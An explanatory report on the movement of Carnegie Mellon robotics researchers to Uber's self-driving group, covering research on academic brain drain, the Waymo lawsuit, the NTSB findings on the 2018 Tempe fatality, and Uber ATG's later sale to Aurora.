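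Vijay Kumar, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, agreed that there was a "brain drain" to industry but argued that a drain in the other direction would mean "we're in the wrong field". He expected companies that tried to build complete products to discover how much basic research they still needed, which would bring more money into universities. Sebastian Thrun was surprised by the scale of Uber's hiring but not concerned. He said research papers were not enough, because somebody had to build the products and bring them to market. Thrun was not neutral, since he had founded the Google project that hired from CMU before Uber did. But self-driving cars support his point, since they gained real momentum only after Google began testing them on public roads.

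Like Thrun, Whittaker wanted roboticists' work to reach the public. He told the same magazine that he had not spent his life on robots for them "to gather dust in a basement". The two differed over whether universities could train replacements quickly enough. Mahoney doubted that companies would always put the people they hired to good use.

The New York Times Magazine took up the subject that September. According to Higher Ed Dive, its article argued that companies like Uber typically do not pay for the slow early research behind a product, so universities would have to compete with industry but need not fear being replaced by it. Claire Le Goues, a CMU computer scientist, thought the article had its facts mostly right and still missed the point. In a blog post, Le Goues, in *Industry vs. Academia, or, the Grey Lady Misses the Point*, made three objections:

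- The article treated an unusual event as a trend, even though it acknowledged that the scale of the hiring had surprised everyone.
- The hiring was mostly good for Pittsburgh, which had plenty of spare property and had already gained from Google's office there. Decades of public spending on research had turned into local jobs.
- The more serious problem was industry's pull on students. A student could earn $15 an hour on a summer research project or $20,000 as an intern at Facebook, followed by a job offer of more than $100,000. Students who took the internship might never find out whether they liked research, and would have a weaker application to graduate school.

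The evidence for her second point is fairly good. Fourth Economy found social media profiles for 196 former NREC employees and calculated that 64 percent had stayed in the Pittsburgh region. People with public profiles may not be typical, but Uber's recruits could stay in the region because their new workplace was next door to NREC.

Her first point holds for hiring a whole group but not for individual professors leaving. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched LinkedIn for tenured and tenure-track AI professors at North American universities who had joined or founded a company. They found 211 between 2004 and 2018, 70 of whom kept a university post. The annual number rose from one in 2004 to 40 in both 2017 and 2018. CMU lost 16, all tenured, which was more than any other university.

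To examine what happened to students, Gofman and Jin then identified 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found AI startups. For each university and year, they compared the number of founders with the share of AI professors who had left in the preceding six years, controlling for lasting differences between universities, general changes over time and each computer science department's ranking. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation was associated with nearly 5 percent fewer founders. The founders' startups also raised about 20 percent less early funding, a drop of $1.66 million from the average. Departures of untenured professors had no significant effect.

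The timing supports the explanation that students lost teaching. Most students who graduated four to six years after a professor left had never overlapped with that professor. The departures had no detectable effect on founders of other information technology startups, which makes a general decline at the affected universities less likely. Universities that lost professors also did not attract fewer of the PhD students who win prestigious fellowships. The effect on the number of AI founders is small in absolute terms. CMU produced 56 in those nine years, and 5 percent of that is about three people.

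Gofman and Jin's study, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, is the most detailed evidence on the question, but it covers only part of NREC's losses. It excludes research professors, and most of the people Uber hired from the center were engineers and technicians who didn't teach. It also measures startups rather than research. For CMU as a whole, it suggests that Le Goues was right to worry about students but too quick to dismiss the loss of individual professors, since the harm to students came partly from those losses.

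*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of research output, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, and that their work tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards. The study covered 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021, according to a literature review, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). The findings fit Mahoney's concern, but publications are a poor measure of what someone like Thrun wanted from industry, because an engineer who stops writing papers to build a working car would count as a loss.

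The financial pull on students has become much stronger since Le Goues wrote. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reported that technology companies were paying new AI graduates high six-figure and even seven-figure salaries, and that some professors feared a brain drain. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), published in *Nature* in February 2026, argued that scientific institutions should put their effort into collaborative, mission-driven organizations instead of trying to match the pay.

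## Uber ATG from its first test cars to its sale

### Road tests in Pittsburgh

The Pittsburgh group had mapping cars on the city's streets by May 2015, about three months after most of the NREC staff resigned. Within another year it had a car that could drive itself, and Uber announced the tests on 19 May 2016, as Korosec (2016) reported in *Uber Rolls Out First Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh*. The car, a hybrid Ford Fusion with radars, laser scanners and high-resolution cameras, also collected mapping data. By 2018, and probably earlier, Uber's cars could drive themselves only on routes that an employee had already driven by hand while the sensors mapped the curbs, signs and traffic signals in detail.

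Passenger rides began on 14 September 2016. *Uber Debuts Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh* (Toh, 2016) called the launch the public unveiling of Uber's "secretive work" on the technology. *Uber riders in Pittsburgh get a taste of driverless future* (Associated Press, 2016) expected dozens of Fusions to pick up riders who had opted in. *Uber Debuts Autonomous Car Fleet* (Automotive Fleet) reported that four cars were open to passengers. Uber had at least a dozen more ready, which may explain the difference.

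Two Uber employees sat in the front of each car. Uber required the driver to take manual control to let pedestrians cross, to get through construction zones and to turn left across traffic. These situations are common on city trips, so the cars still relied heavily on their drivers. Even so, the group had begun public rides about 20 months after its first recruits joined.

Uber ATG grew quickly. By March 2018 it had more than 1,000 employees and was testing in Pittsburgh, San Francisco, Toronto, and Tempe and Scottsdale, Arizona, according to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report also lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. Test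 cars hit something in only two. One struck a bent post in a bicycle lane, and the other struck a parked car when its safety driver steered away from an oncoming vehicle.

### Otto and the Waymo lawsuit

In 2016 Uber bought Otto, a startup developing self-driving trucks, for a reported $680 million. Its founder, Anthony Levandowski, had led work at Google's self-driving project on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. He had left Google to start Otto a few months before Uber bought it, according to *Uber settles Waymo industrial espionage case for $245 million*. Levandowski then ran Uber's self-driving program, which included the Pittsburgh group.

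Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, sued Uber in February 2017. It accused Levandowski of taking 14,000 documents and Uber's executives, including Kalanick, of colluding with him. Waymo also claimed that Uber's lidar technology was identical to its own, according to SiliconANGLE's *Uber and Waymo trade theft battle ends in surprise $245M settlement* (2018). The dispute concerned files from Google, not anything the recruits might have brought from CMU.

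The trial began in February 2018 and ended after four days, when the companies settled, so the jury never decided whether Uber had used the trade secrets. Uber gave Waymo 0.34 percent of its shares and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software. The shares were worth about $245 million at the $72 billion valuation in DW's *Uber and Waymo settle dispute* (2018). IndustryWeek calculated $184 million, using the average price SoftBank had just paid for Uber stock. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, had originally sought $1.86 billion.

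Uber's total cost was higher. The Financial Times put it at close to $350 million, according to Popa (2026), in *Uber put $100m into the company that hired Anthony Levandowski*. That figure presumably includes legal fees as well as the shares. Uber also lost Levandowski, and Eric Meyhofer took charge of the group in April 2017. The affair contributed to Kalanick's removal as chief executive that year. In a separate criminal case, a court sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in 2021.

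### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself around an 11.2-mile loop in Tempe, Arizona, with one safety driver on board. At 9:58 p.m. it hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. She died at the scene. It was the first death in the United States involving a self-driving car, according to IEN's *NTSB Releases Report on Fatal Self-Driving Accident* (2019).

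Herzberg was crossing 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A brick design on the median looked like a path, although the median had signs against crossing there. The road was dry, and NTSB investigators found the streetlights bright enough for an attentive driver to see her.

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
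| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected Herzberg; the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Lidar detected an unknown object; the system treated it as stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | The system classified her as a vehicle again |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The system classified her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then traveling along the next lane |
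| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; the system planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle again, directly in the car's path; the system recognized an emergency but held back its brakes |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The safety driver took the steering wheel |

The car's sensors therefore detected Herzberg for more than five seconds, but the system had difficulty predicting where she would go. It predicted an object's path from the places where it had already detected the object and the usual goal of an object of that type. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new, so each change erased the evidence that Herzberg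 was moving sideways across the road.

The goals the system assumed for objects also did not help it predict Herzberg's path. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. It could assume that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane, which would have taken Herzberg past the car rather than in front of it. Even a correct classification would not have been enough, because the system did not expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

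### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so they programmed the system to wait one second when it detected an emergency. They called this delay "action suppression". During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the safety driver could take over. The system did not warn the driver when the delay began.

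An emergency was any situation that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity, or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. After the delay, the system would brake up to these limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe. The Volvo's brakes could have slowed the car by about 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road.

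The one-second delay probably mattered much less than the preceding 4.4 seconds, when the system was tracking Herzberg without recognizing that she was crossing. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the system had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its own limits, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, compared with the actual 39, because the braking force could not have built up fast enough.

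Volvo fitted the XC90 with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could respond to pedestrians. Uber disabled them in self-driving mode because their radar used the same frequencies as Uber's own, and because the brakes could not choose between commands from two systems. A standard XC90 with an inattentive driver might well have spared Herzberg's life. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of her movements, and its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

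### The safety driver and Uber's supervision

The safety driver had completed three weeks of training and driven this route 73 times in self-driving mode. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward where she had put her phone. One of these glances lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg on the next lap.

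She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and up one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which drivers recorded unusual events, but its data showed that she had not touched it at the time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to brake or steer.

The board named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and concluded that Uber ATG's "inadequate safety culture" had contributed. People are poor at watching for rare failures in an automated system, and they tend to become less attentive as the system becomes more reliable, which researchers call automation complacency. Uber relied on its drivers to catch the system's mistakes but did little to counter this tendency.

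In the fall of 2017, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Until then, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second person could have spotted Herzberg and would have made it harder for the driver to watch television.

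Every car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the recordings they did check showed 18 drivers breaking Uber's phone policy. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked the recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash. Uber ATG also had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety.

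The board named two further contributing factors. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly suggested she was impaired. Arizona had not required Uber to apply for permission to test or to explain how it would manage the risks.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and in 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offense of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

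### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's right to test in the state a week later, and in May 2018 the company closed its Tempe operation. When tests resumed on 20 December 2018, they covered a one-mile loop near the group's headquarters in Pittsburgh.

| | At the time of the crash | After tests resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Change of classification | System discarded an object's earlier positions | System keeps them |
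| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | No assumption that they might cross | System allows for crossing |
| Emergency braking | One-second delay; no hard braking just to reduce harm | No delay; hard braking even if a crash is unavoidable |
| Volvo's safety systems | Off in self-driving mode | On |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Driver supervision | Occasional review of recordings | Camera system with a chime for the driver and a report to the supervisor |
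| Maximum speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber also set up a separate safety department and hired an outside specialist to lead it. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with a September 2018 version of its software, the software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had already studied this crash closely, so the test shows that it had fixed the particular fault, but not how well the software would handle other situations.

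Wider testing took much longer to resume. Uber did not return to San Francisco's streets until March 2020, according to Carey (2020) in *Uber ditches AV division in deal with Aurora Technologies*.

### Outside investors and the sale to Aurora

Uber found outside investors for the group while its cars were still driving slowly around Pittsburgh. On 18 April 2019, Toyota (2019) announced that it, the car-parts maker DENSO and the SoftBank Vision Fund would invest $1 billion in a new company that would hold Uber ATG. Toyota and DENSO would together provide $667 million and SoftBank $333 million. Toyota also promised up to $300 million over three years toward developing cars for mass production. The deal valued the group at $7.25 billion including the new money, so the investors received about 14 percent of the new company.

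Uber ATG was spending roughly $500 million a year and would have run out of money by the end of 2021, according to *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020). Some of Uber's investors had spent months urging Dara Khosrowshahi, Kalanick's successor, to reconsider the project. Khosrowshahi was also trying to make Uber profitable in 2021.

On 7 December 2020 Uber agreed to transfer the group to Aurora. It received shares instead of cash, and it had to put in cash of its own. Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), its filing with the U.S. securities regulator, sets out the main terms:

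- Uber would invest $400 million in Aurora.
- Uber would own about 26 percent of Aurora. Together with Uber ATG's outside investors and the employees who stayed on, it would hold about 40 percent.
- The two companies would work together to offer self-driving cars on Uber's ride-hailing network.

Khosrowshahi also joined Aurora's board. Uber completed the transfer in January 2021.

Uber ATG sold for far less than its 2019 valuation. People familiar with the deal told Chapman and Hull that it valued Aurora at $10 billion, which would make the combined 40 percent worth $4 billion. Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) valued Uber ATG at that amount, down 45 percent. But Uber had also paid $400 million for its part of those shares. Subtracting that cash leaves a value of about $3.6 billion for the group, half what it was worth 20 months earlier.

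Uber ATG had about 1,200 employees, twice as many as Aurora. Smart Cities Dive (2020), citing Wired, reported that Aurora would take them all, but Uber's filing referred only to employees "who continue their employment with Aurora". Many ATG employees worked in Pittsburgh, where Aurora already had an office. Those who joined Aurora would work for Urmson, who had left CMU for Google years before Uber came to the city.

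Aurora (2020) announced that its first product would be a self-driving truck, with passenger cars to follow. Highway freight avoids many of the complications of city streets, and Aurora had already begun testing in Texas. Uber had hired the group to replace the drivers of its own cars, but the group's first task at Aurora was to help develop self-driving trucks.

### Aurora and Uber since the sale

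Aurora now runs driverless trucks. In July 2025 it began driverless operations at night and opened a terminal in Phoenix, and in October it extended its driverless service from Fort Worth to El Paso. That December the trucking company Detmar chose Aurora to supply a larger fleet for work with a major energy producer.

Uber sold Aurora shares in June 2026, and in August it was reportedly selling another 72 million at $6.62 each, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *优步据称以每股6.62美元的价格出售7200万股Aurora股票* (2026). The August sale would raise about $477 million, more than the cash Uber paid Aurora in 2020, but Uber also gave up ATG in exchange for its stake.

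Uber now relies on cars developed by other companies for driverless rides, including Waymo, its opponent in the trade-secrets case. This spares Uber much of the cost of research but leaves it exposed to the same threat from rivals as in 2015. The investor website Insider Monkey has raised doubts about the arrangement in *Is Uber (UBER) Losing Waymo Partnership?*. It has also reported, in *Uber Cuts 10% of its Workforce to Fund a $10 Billion Robotaxi Bet*, that Uber was cutting a tenth of its staff to fund a $10 billion investment in robotaxis. The website is a weak source for both claims.

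Uber has also invested in Atoms, which its former chief executive, Kalanick, founded after leaving Uber. Atoms raised $1.7 billion in July 2026 from investors including Uber, according to *Kalanick raises $1.7B for Atoms, and Uber invests too* (Dina, 2026). In September the Financial Times put Uber's stake at $100 million. Its unnamed sources said that Atoms was developing robotaxi technology under Levandowski, whose company Pronto it had bought in March, and that it had held early talks about using the technology on Uber's network.

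Atoms denied this. Popa reported that it called itself "an industrial software company" with "no plans to enter the saturated robotaxi market". But Atoms also said that Uber was a partner and might use Atoms' technology for ride-hailing if that proved helpful. Atoms could supply such technology without running its own robotaxi service, so the denial does not entirely rule out what the newspaper's sources described. Uber declined to comment.
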